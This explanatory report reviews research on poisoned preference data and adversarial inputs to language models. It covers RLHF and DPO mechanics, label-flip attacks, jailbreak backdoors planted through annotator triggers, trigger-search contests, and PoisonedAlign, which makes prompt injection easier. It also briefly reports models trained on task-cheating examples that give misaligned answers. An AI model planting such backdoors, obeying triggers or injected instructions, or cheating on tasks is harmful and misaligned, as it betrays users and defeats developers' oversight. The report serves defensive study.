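# How robustness to corrupted feedback and robustness to adversarial inputs affect each other in trained models

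## Two ways a preference-trained model can fail

A preference-trained model is a language model trained on comparisons between responses. Its developers collect prompts, gather two responses to each, and label which response is better. Together, the prompts, responses and labels are called preference data. Training on this data makes the model more likely to write responses like the better ones. Most chat assistants are trained this way in some form, and it is partly how they learn to refuse dangerous requests.

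A preference-trained model can fail in two ways. Some of its training labels may be false, because a rater made a mistake or someone tampered with them, and the model learns from these along with the rest. Or training may go well, but someone may later write an input that makes the model misbehave. Developers have defences against both problems, and a defence against one could make the model more vulnerable to the other, make it less vulnerable, or make no difference. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how preference training works and where each problem arises.

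### How preference training works

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks into three steps. A model pretrained on large amounts of text only continues whatever it reads, so developers first fine-tune it on example answers until it responds to requests. Next, they have it write pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, on those choices. Finally, the first model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its scores.

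Suppose a user asks what to do about a late rent payment. One response suggests writing to the landlord and proposing a date, the other suggests ignoring the letters, and an annotator picks the first. The record holds an order and no grades, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ is

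$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The chance that a person picks the higher-scoring response depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Under this rule, people will sometimes pick the lower-scoring response, so some inconsistency in the labels is normal.

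Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a record with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, which is small when the preferred response scores clearly higher.

The policy step has a restraint built in. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its goal as

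$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from the first step. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward responses unlike any that the reward model learned from, where the scores mean little. The policy isn't trained directly on the labels, so a wrong label affects it only by changing the reward model.

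Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) to do without the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the fact that, for any reward function, the best policy under the goal above is the reference model reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which a policy has multiplied the reference model's probability of a response. Solving for the reward then gives, for the best policy, $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(y) + \log Z(x)\big]$. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards,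 so it cancels. What remains is a margin $h$ that developers can compute from the policy and the reference model alone, with $\rho$ now taken for the policy in training:

$$h = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big], \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(h) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-h}\big).$$

This is the logistic loss from two-class classification, applied to $h$. The margin $h$ is positive when the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is larger for the preferred response than for the rejected one. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so $h = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

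The gradient of the loss is weighted by $\sigma(-h)$, where $h$ is the margin. This weight is 0.5 at the start, about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, and about 0.95 if the margin is −3, so the pairs that the model currently ranks against the label affect training most. This is sensible when the labels are right, but swapping a pair's label changes the sign of its margin. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 3 then enters the loss at −3 and pushes the model in the wrong direction with nearly full weight. Corrected versions of the loss are designed to reduce this effect.

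RLHF and DPO are now one stage of a longer training process, which in Lambert's account also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert notes that in most of the popular datasets for methods like DPO, a strong language model, rather than a person, picks the better response. Such a model has its own biases, for example toward longer answers, and it can repeat the same mistake across a whole dataset, which a group of tired human annotators probably would not do.

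### How preference data goes wrong

Feedback is corrupted when preference data contains wrong labels, accidental or deliberate, or planted examples. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes random noise, label-flipping attacks and data-injection attacks. A method built to withstand random noise may do little against either kind of attack.

Label noise is error that no attacker chose. In its simplest form, every label flips with the same probability ε. Im and Li (2025) call this ε-mislabeled data in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They also define a form in which errors are more common when the two responses are close in quality. The annotator picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap in reward and $\omega$ is the level of uncertainty. With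 $\omega = 1$, a pair with a gap of 4 gets the wrong label about 2% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 0.2 about 45% of the time. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents a more general model, in which the chance of a flip depends on the content of the record and on how the two responses relate. Im and Li cite concerns that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular public dataset, are noisy.

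In a label-flipping attack, an attacker chooses which labels to reverse. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers a malicious annotator who can change the label but not the prompt or the responses, and calls this arguably the most realistic case. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026), which concerns training labels in general, allows the attacker to inspect the data and then change any share of the labels below one half. Uniform noise is the special case in which the attacker picks labels at random.

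An attacker's ability to choose which labels to flip matters a great deal, even when the number of wrong labels stays the same. In an imaginary dataset of 10,000 records, 200 teach the model to refuse a certain kind of request. Flipping labels at random at a rate of 1% reverses about 100 labels, on average two of them among those 200. An attacker with the same overall error rate can flip 100 of the 200, reversing half of the refusal examples.

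An attacker poisons a dataset by deliberately inserting or relabelling training examples, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that an attacker who only flips labels is limited to comparisons that already exist. An attacker who can insert examples also writes the prompts and responses, and so can add material that the dataset never contained. The labels on inserted examples can even be correct. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call an attack "clean label" if a human judge would agree with the label on every modified example. Searching a dataset for mistaken labels will not find these examples.

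### Inputs that break a finished model

An adversarial input is an input that someone designs after training to make a model fail. It does not change the training data. For an image classifier, it may be a photograph with small changes to the pixels. For a language model, it is usually a prompt worded to cause the failure. The attacker may know the model's weights or may only be able to send prompts and read the replies.

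Two kinds of adversarial input matter most for language models. A jailbreak is a prompt, normally written by the user, that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use "prompt injection" more broadly and call this kind indirect. They attribute many such weaknesses to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

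The table sets out where in a model's life each problem enters. Its fourth row is the one that does not fit neatly.

| Problem | When it enters | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | While raters compare responses | Nothing (there is no attacker) |
| Label flips | During or after labelling, before training | Labels on existing records |
| Inserted examples | While developers assemble the data | Whole records |
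| Backdoor | Before training, and again after release | Some training records, then an input |
| Jailbreak | After release | The user's prompt |
| Prompt injection | After release | Documents or pages that the model reads |

### Why a backdoor belongs to both sides

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, phrase, style or other pattern. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues observe that, among the attacks on classifiers and other predictive systems in the literature, only backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data.

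Defenders therefore have two chances to stop a backdoor. Training that resists corrupted data might keep the model from learning the link between trigger and behaviour, and a defence against adversarial inputs might block the behaviour when the trigger appears. An outside tester can easily mistake a backdoor for a jailbreak, because in both cases a strange prompt produces a forbidden answer. The difference is that an attacker put the backdoor there deliberately, whereas a jailbreak exploits a weakness that training happened to leave. Comparing the model with one trained on clean data can settle which it is.

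Poisoning does not always produce a backdoor. Fendley and colleagues include attacks in which the attacker changes nothing at test time, and the poisoned model misbehaves on inputs that other people write in good faith.

### A test for whether one defence affects the other

In this report, an interaction is a change in one kind of robustness caused by a treatment aimed at the other. For example, adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs or internal activations they have perturbed to make it fail, might change how much damage poisoned data does. Similarly, a method for tolerating wrong labels might change how easily jailbreaks succeed.

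Detecting this requires four models, one for each combination of treatment (with or without) and training data (clean or corrupted). The usual measurement is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. The next table uses invented figures for an example in which the treatment is adversarial training and the corruption is a backdoor. The tester tries both ordinary jailbreaks and harmful requests that contain the backdoor's trigger.

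| Preference data | Training | Jailbreak success, no trigger | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | 40% | 3% |
| Clean | Adversarial | 10% | 3% |
| Poisoned | Ordinary | 42% | 60% |
| Poisoned | Adversarial | 12% | 85% |

Adversarial training reduces jailbreak success by 30 points whether the data is clean or poisoned. With poisoned data, however, the trigger works 25 points more often after adversarial training than before it. In the clean rows, the trigger phrase does not work even after adversarial training, because the model never learned it. This rules out the possibility that adversarial training made the phrase persuasive by itself, so the 25-point increase comes from combining poisoning with adversarial training.

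The interaction appears only when an experiment varies the treatment and measures the kind of robustness that the treatment was not designed to improve. A paper that reported only the jailbreak column could accurately describe a successful defence while missing the other effects. A poisoning study that compared only the two ordinarily trained models could accurately report a rise from 3% to 60%, but it would provide no information about adversarial training.

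The clean rows are even more useful when the treatment is aimed at the labels. Suppose, again with invented figures, that jailbreaks succeed 40% of the time after ordinary training on clean data and 60% of the time after ordinary training on corrupted data, and that a method for tolerating wrong labels brings both figures to 50%. The method lowers the success rate by 10 points on corrupted data but raises it by 10 points on clean data. The clean data has no wrong labels to correct, so the increase is a side effect of the method itself. (Real preference data always contains some noise, so "clean" is an approximation.) If the two effects simply add up, then on corrupted data the method lowered the rate by 20 points by undoing the damage from wrong labels, and its side effect raised the rate by 10. An experimenter who trained only on corrupted data would see the net improvement but could not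 separate the two effects.

That 20-point figure is noisy because it is a difference between two differences. With 100 independent attack attempts on each of the four models, its standard error is about 10 points, not counting variation between training runs. The attack success rate also needs to be paired with a measure of how well the model handles harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has a jailbreak success rate of zero but is useless.

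## Jailbreak backdoors planted through preference labels

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) introduced an attack that plants a jailbreak backdoor through preference labels, and tested it on the whole RLHF process. The attacker is one annotator among many, who contributes prompts containing a secret trigger and labels the more harmful response as the better one. The attacker cannot write the responses, change other people's labels or interfere with the training run. If the attack works, the finished model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with any of them when the trigger is present, even on topics the poisoned examples didn't cover. Rando and Tramèr call this a universal backdoor.

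### The reward model breaks long before the policy

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on HH-RLHF, the public dataset whose noisy labels Im and Li discuss, because collecting new annotations would have cost too much. They altered a random share of its roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons and trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. They measured the damage first in the reward model and then in the policy.

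A reward model gets a test pair right if it scores the safer response higher. The table gives its accuracy when every test prompt contains the trigger.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples (approximate) | 7B accuracy with trigger | 13B accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,700 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
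| 5% | 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

With the trigger, accuracy averaged over the two sizes falls from 75% to 44% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and to about 31% at 4%. Without the trigger, it stays between 73% and 77% at every rate.

An accuracy of 44% is close to chance, so at that poisoning rate the reward model has mostly lost its preference for safe responses on triggered prompts but has not yet gained a firm preference for harmful ones. A complete reversal would lower accuracy to about 25%, because the model would misrank the 75% of pairs it ordinarily ranks correctly. Both reward models come close to this at a 5% poisoning rate.

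Backdooring the policy took much more poisoned data than corrupting the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had it answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. A reward model trained on clean data then scored the answers for harmfulness, with the trigger deleted from the prompt so it could not affect the score. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%. At 4%, the policy lacked the universal backdoor, although the reward model already ranked most triggered pairs incorrectly. The trigger had no effect on a policy trained on clean data.

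Two changes lowered the share of poisoned data the attack needed to 3%. One was to run PPO for two passes over the data instead of one, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%. The other was to poison only prompts about murder. That attack often succeeded on murder prompts but worked poorly on other kinds of harm.

### Why the backdoor passes poorly from one model to the other

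Part of the explanation is in the formula for the best policy, which reweights the reference model by the reward. For a harmful answer $y_h$ and a safe answer $y_s$ to the same prompt, it gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_s \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_h) - r(x,y_s).$$

Accuracy depends only on the sign of $\Delta$, while the policy depends on its size. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to 1% of triggered requests and a safe one to the rest. If $\Delta/\beta$ is 1, the best policy gives a harmful answer about 3% of the time. If $\Delta/\beta$ is 5, it does so 60% of the time. The reward models behind these two policies would have the same accuracy because both rank the harmful answer first.

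Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model's errors became more confident as the poisoning rate rose. This matters because accuracy alone cannot explain the jump in the policy's behavior. The 7B reward model's accuracy with the trigger fell only from 30.4% to 28.2% between the poisoning rate at which the attack failed and the rate at which it worked.

The attacker also loses control during reinforcement learning. The developer reuses the attacker's prompts, trigger included, but the policy now writes the responses and the reward model scores them. If the policy rarely writes harmful answers, the reward model can rarely reward them. With the 1% figure from above and one response per prompt, a dataset with 425 triggered prompts would yield about four harmful answers in a single pass, and one with 2,130 would yield about 21. On the other 95% or more of the prompts, the reward model rewards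 safe answers, and the policy can easily generalize this behaviour to triggered prompts. More poison therefore helps the attacker both by enlarging $\Delta$ and by giving the policy more chances to produce the rewarded behaviour.

The attack depends heavily on this reuse of prompts. If a developer drew fresh prompts for the reinforcement learning stage, the trigger would not appear in them, and the policy could learn the backdoor only indirectly, if at all. Rando and Tramèr call the reuse a crucial assumption and point out that it held in the published training process they copied, which also had no check for hostile labels.

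### Does tolerance of label noise protect against poison?

Annotators often disagree about which response is better, so RLHF already has to work with many wrong labels. Rando and Tramèr guess that RLHF held up so well because whatever makes it robust to those labels may also reduce the effect of planted ones.

Their own measurements make this hard to believe. Labels enter RLHF through the reward model, so tolerance of wrong labels should show up there. But 212 examples were enough to disrupt the reward model, and the stage that resisted is not trained directly on labels.

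Planted labels also affect learning differently from random noise. Random errors on similar prompts point in different directions and partly cancel out, while the attacker's labels all point the same way and share a trigger that no clean example contains. A reward model can therefore fit them without getting any ordinary example wrong. A correction for random flips doesn't help much because it assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, and nearly all the labels on triggered examples are.

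The guess has some support, because Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker by reversing labels already in the dataset. Where the original annotator had made a mistake, the reversal marked the safer response as better, and the poisoned example worked against the attack. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, this happens in about a quarter of the poisoned examples. A real attacker who read both responses would not have this problem. To see how much careful selection helps, they also poisoned only the pairs that a clean reward model scored as furthest apart in harmfulness. At a 3% poisoning rate, this lowered the 7B reward model's accuracy to 29%, against 38% for random selection, but at 0.5% it was slightly less effective than random selection. They judged the two attacks to be about equally strong.

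*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures how easily poisoned preference data changes a model, provides a more direct test. It compares DPO on Llama-2-7B with rDPO, a version that corrects for randomly flipped labels. The attack was meant to make responses less helpful or less harmless when the trigger was present. It lowered the scores by an average of 30.0 points under DPO and 28.6 under rDPO, so rDPO's correction for label noise gave almost no protection.

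Identity preference optimization (IPO), which changes the DPO loss to limit overfitting, did better, with an average drop of 22.7 points. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because it overfits less. But IPO did worse without the trigger, where the poisoned model's helpfulness differed from a clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for ordinary DPO. These figures come from a single base model, and a gap of one or two points between methods could easily be due to chance. Still, the results give no sign that noise tolerance and resistance to backdoors are linked.

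### Poisoning DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the backdoor to pass through. If that extra step were what protected RLHF, DPO should be much easier to poison.

Fu and colleagues ran DPO on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one set of attacks, the poisoned examples taught the model to mention a chosen company or political subject whenever the trigger appeared. The 3% poisoning rate came from Best-of-Venom, an earlier attack on RLHF. They measured success as the increase in how often the model mentioned the target, compared with a model trained on clean data. Averaged over four targets, success ranged from under 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, success rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. Both Yi-1.5 models were barely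 affected.

The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers on Llama-3-8B with the poisoning rate and target fixed, and success ranged from 5 to 97 points. Triggers that looked out of place in the conversation tended to work best. Rando and Tramèr had found that every trigger they tried worked about equally well on the reward model, so testing only the reward model would miss this variation. Because success varies so much with the trigger, a poisoning rate such as 3% is by itself a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is.

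Fu and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to how often the model mentioned the target. For Llama-3-8B and one company, the fit was

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the mention and $r$ is the poisoning rate, both as fractions. Taken as a natural logarithm, this means that each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The model mentions the company in 0.06% of responses with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

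Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their curve for this model suggests less cause for alarm, since the effect is close to zero below a poisoning rate of 1% and then climbs steeply. The formula also cannot hold at every rate. The formula for Qwen-1.5-14B and the same company passes 100% at a rate of 4.8%, so the real curve must flatten before that point.

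The steep part lies roughly where Rando and Tramèr's policy changed, between 3% and 5%. The two attacks' goals are too different for a close comparison, but the similarity raises the possibility that something other than the handover between two models is limiting the poison's effect.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found the same barrier inside a single model. Most of their work uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. With this method, their backdoors succeeded on 82% to 100% of held-out triggered inputs at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. They also tried DPO with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned to make the model speak negatively about a certain subject whenever it came up. Success on new prompts rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B, but from 1% to only 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

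The models had nevertheless learned the poisoned labels. Wu and colleagues measured how often each model gave the attacker's preferred response the higher probability in the poisoned training pairs. This share rose from 6.5% before training to 98.7% afterwards for Pythia, and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the DPO loss may be responsible. A model can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected responses by making the rejected one less likely, without making the preferred one more likely. Even if the preferred response becomes a hundred times more likely, it may still be far less likely than the many ordinary answers the model could write. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, directly raises the probability of the attacker's text.

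This resembles what happened in RLHF, where the reward model ranked responses as the attacker wanted but the policy kept writing safe ones. In Wu and colleagues' test, a single network did both. These models therefore seem to be protected by the difference between ranking two given responses and writing a new one, which remains when developers drop the separate reward model.

The gap between ranking and writing could partly reflect memorization, because they measured ranking on pairs the model had trained on and writing on prompts it had never seen. Testing how the models rank new triggered pairs would show whether it does. They also ran each configuration only once, and their trigger was a conversation topic, which may be harder to learn than a fixed phrase.

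### Share of the data or number of examples

If an attacker needs to poison 5% of the data, a larger dataset makes the attack harder. In a dataset of a million comparisons, the attacker would have to control 50,000. But if the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, the roughly 2,130 that worked for Rando and Tramèr would still be enough, at only about 0.2% of the million.

Outside preference training, there is strong evidence that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.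 The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Supervised fine-tuning gave the same picture, this time with a jailbreak backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate barely changed. They summarized the results with the formula

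$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for $k$ shows how weak the effect of dataset size is. For any fixed success rate, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about three to the number of poisoned examples required. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations would fit their data about as well, so the formula is best read as a description of this experiment.

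These results cast doubt on one of Rando and Tramèr's conclusions. They had also trained models with supervised fine-tuning alone, on data with 5% and 10% poison, and found that the backdoor did not extend to new prompts. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, SPY Lab's blog post about the experiment, states as a general rule that RLHF can create universal backdoors and supervised fine-tuning cannot. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning did create a backdoor that worked on harmful questions kept out of training. One of their models, trained on 1,000 examples including 100 poisoned ones, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all harmful requests without it.

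The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Souly and colleagues started from a model that already refused harmful requests, and they used full harmful answers taken from jailbroken models. They also paired every poisoned example with a refusal to a harmful question without the trigger, which made the trigger's role clear.

Neither result settles whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more in preference data. Rando and Tramèr kept the size of their dataset fixed, so raising the poisoned share also raised the number of poisoned examples. Fu and colleagues' curve has the same limitation. Rando and Tramèr argue that the share matters more, because two passes of PPO at 3% included more triggered prompts in total than one pass at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. But the reward model in the 3% run was also trained on fewer poisoned labels, and repeating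 a prompt is not the same as adding a new one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share.

The number of poisoned comparisons and their share of the data probably have different effects in the two stages of RLHF. Fitting a reward model is ordinary supervised learning on labelled examples, so the number should matter, as it did for Souly and colleagues' models. The share may matter more in the policy stage, where it determines how often triggered prompts appear among those that reward safe answers. An experimenter could check this by holding the number of poisoned comparisons at 2,000 and adding clean ones. Until someone does, developers have little reason to count on a large preference dataset to protect them.

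### Clean data can make poison stronger

Adding clean data may even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to speak German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt included a particular first name, which served as the trigger. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists, whose prompts contained other names or none, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts with the trigger name and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

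The pattern also appeared with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the same model on examples of cheating on a task, each with a system prompt that asked the model to cheat. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when all of the training data was poisoned, and 15.7% of the time when only a fifth of it was.

Their explanation concerns what the model takes the behaviour to be about. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model has no way to tell which of them goes with the behaviour, and it attributes the behaviour mostly to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as

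$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $L$ is the fraction of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L = 0.03$ on their own and 0.76 once 100,000 closely matching clean examples join them. Clean data cannot make up for a shortage of poison, because $L$ never exceeds $1/(1 + c/n_p)$. With 500 poisoned examples the ceiling is 0.25.

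The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists before it learned anything, and unrelated clean data did not produce the German backdoor. Dilution also stopped helping once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example.

Clarke and colleagues did not test preference training. They cite Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold as a case in which clean data weakens poison, but that experiment replaced clean examples with poisoned ones in a dataset of fixed size, so it cannot show what happens when a developer adds clean data to a fixed amount of poison. Preference data seems suited to the dilution effect in one respect. Nearly all the clean examples in a harmlessness dataset are harmful requests in the same format as the poisoned ones, but without the trigger and with the opposite label, and Clarke and colleagues found this kind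 of contrast most effective. It is unknown whether the effect would appear in a reward model, in a policy or in neither.

Developers who screen a suspicious batch of data by training a test model on it alone could miss a backdoor that appears only when the batch is mixed into the main dataset.

### Searching for the trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor could try to find the trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest built around this task. The organizers used poisoned RLHF to plant a different trigger in each of five Llama-2 7B models, with a poisoning rate of 25% to make the backdoors strong. Contestants had full access to the models and to a clean reward model. For each poisoned model, they had to find a short string that, when added to any question, made the model's answers as harmful as possible. The string could not contain instructions.

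Twelve teams submitted valid entries. Each entry's score was the sum of the average rewards over the five models, so a lower score meant more harmful responses. The score was 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best two teams reached −33.4 and −29.7. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another almost exactly.

Both of these teams compared the five models, which all came from the same base model. A real developer could rarely do this, because it requires more than one such model. The internal representations of the words in a trigger had changed more in the model with that trigger than in the other four. The winning team used this difference to cut the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models. The high poisoning rate may also have left unusually clear traces, and Rando and colleagues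 note that the methods might not work as well at the 5% rate that an attacker needs.

Other entries used no such comparison. The third-placed team, for instance, adapted an existing method for finding ordinary jailbreaks. The method adjusts a string step by step to make a harmful answer more likely. This kind of trigger search is the same optimization problem as jailbreak search, because both look for a string that makes a model's answers less safe across many requests.

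On one model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did, with an average reward of −7.1 compared with −5.2. The two shared no tokens. The string may have been another way to activate the backdoor, or a jailbreak that would work just as well on an unpoisoned model, but the contest had no unpoisoned version of the policy to test it on. A developer who finds a working string could therefore stop searching too soon, having found an ordinary weakness but not the planted trigger. Blocking the string would then leave the backdoor in place, and removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown requires other methods, such as some forms of adversarial training.

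A backdoor may respond to more than one exact string. Fu and colleagues poisoned data with triggers that referred to particular dates, and the backdoor also responded to later dates that were not in the training data.

### Ordinary jailbreaks on a poisoned model

These attacks are meant to change the model's behaviour only when the trigger is present, unlike poisoning meant to weaken a model against many prompts at once. By the researchers' measures, behaviour without the trigger mostly stays the same. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned policies answered harmful requests without the trigger about as safely as clean policies did. Most of the models in PoisonBench stayed within two points of their clean versions on the targeted behaviour.

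But a plain harmful request is the easiest test of a model's refusals. None of these experiments compared how often standard jailbreaks without the trigger succeed on poisoned and clean models. A poisoned model could refuse every plain request and still be easier to jailbreak than a clean one, because training made some unusual strings turn off its refusals.

A few measurements address the question indirectly. Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with phrases that resembled the trigger. The model that refused every harmful request without the trigger complied with 7% of those containing a similar phrase. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment on cheating, a system prompt that only resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model. A backdoor therefore seems to make the model somewhat more vulnerable to prompts that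 resemble its trigger. This could help a jailbreak that happened to resemble the trigger, but it would not help most jailbreaks.

Before the competition began, the organizers added random strings to harmful questions, and the average reward fell in all five poisoned models. It fell by 0.2 to 2.5 points in four of them and by 3.3 points in the fifth, where it dropped below zero. The poisoning may not be the cause, because random strings may also lower the reward in clean models, and the organizers did not report that comparison.

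The missing experiment would take little new work, because Rando and Tramèr trained clean and poisoned policies in the same way and released the most important of their models. It mainly requires running a standard set of jailbreaks on both. The tester would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, since a poisoned model that refuses more often in general could look safer in a jailbreak test. When Souly and colleagues gave their models harmless questions that sounded dangerous, the original Llama model refused 6% of them, a version fine-tuned on clean data refused 29%, and a poisoned version refused 39%.

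## Poisoned training data that weakens a model against many prompts

The backdoors described so far help only someone who knows, or happens to find, the trigger. An attacker could instead poison a model so that anyone can break it more easily. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with an attack called PoisonedAlign in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*. Their results are the most direct evidence that corrupted preference data can make a model more vulnerable to adversarial inputs in general.

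### Preference data that makes prompt injection easier

The attacker adds examples to the preference data that teach the model to follow instructions injected into the text it processes. The attacker can do this, for instance, by publishing a contaminated dataset or misusing a chatbot's feedback buttons. The attacker doesn't need to know which tasks people will later use the model for.

Shao and colleagues drew 1,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, HH-RLHF and ORCA-DPO, and added 100 poisoned examples to each sample, so about 9% of the data was poisoned. They used DPO to train four open models on this data. They then tested the models on all 49 combinations of seven ordinary language tasks, such as detecting spam and correcting grammar, with one task as the user's request and the other as the injected instruction.

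The table gives average results for the strongest of five prompt-injection attacks. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a model gets credit only for carrying out the injected task and ignoring the user's.

| Model | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | ORCA-DPO, clean | ORCA-DPO, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
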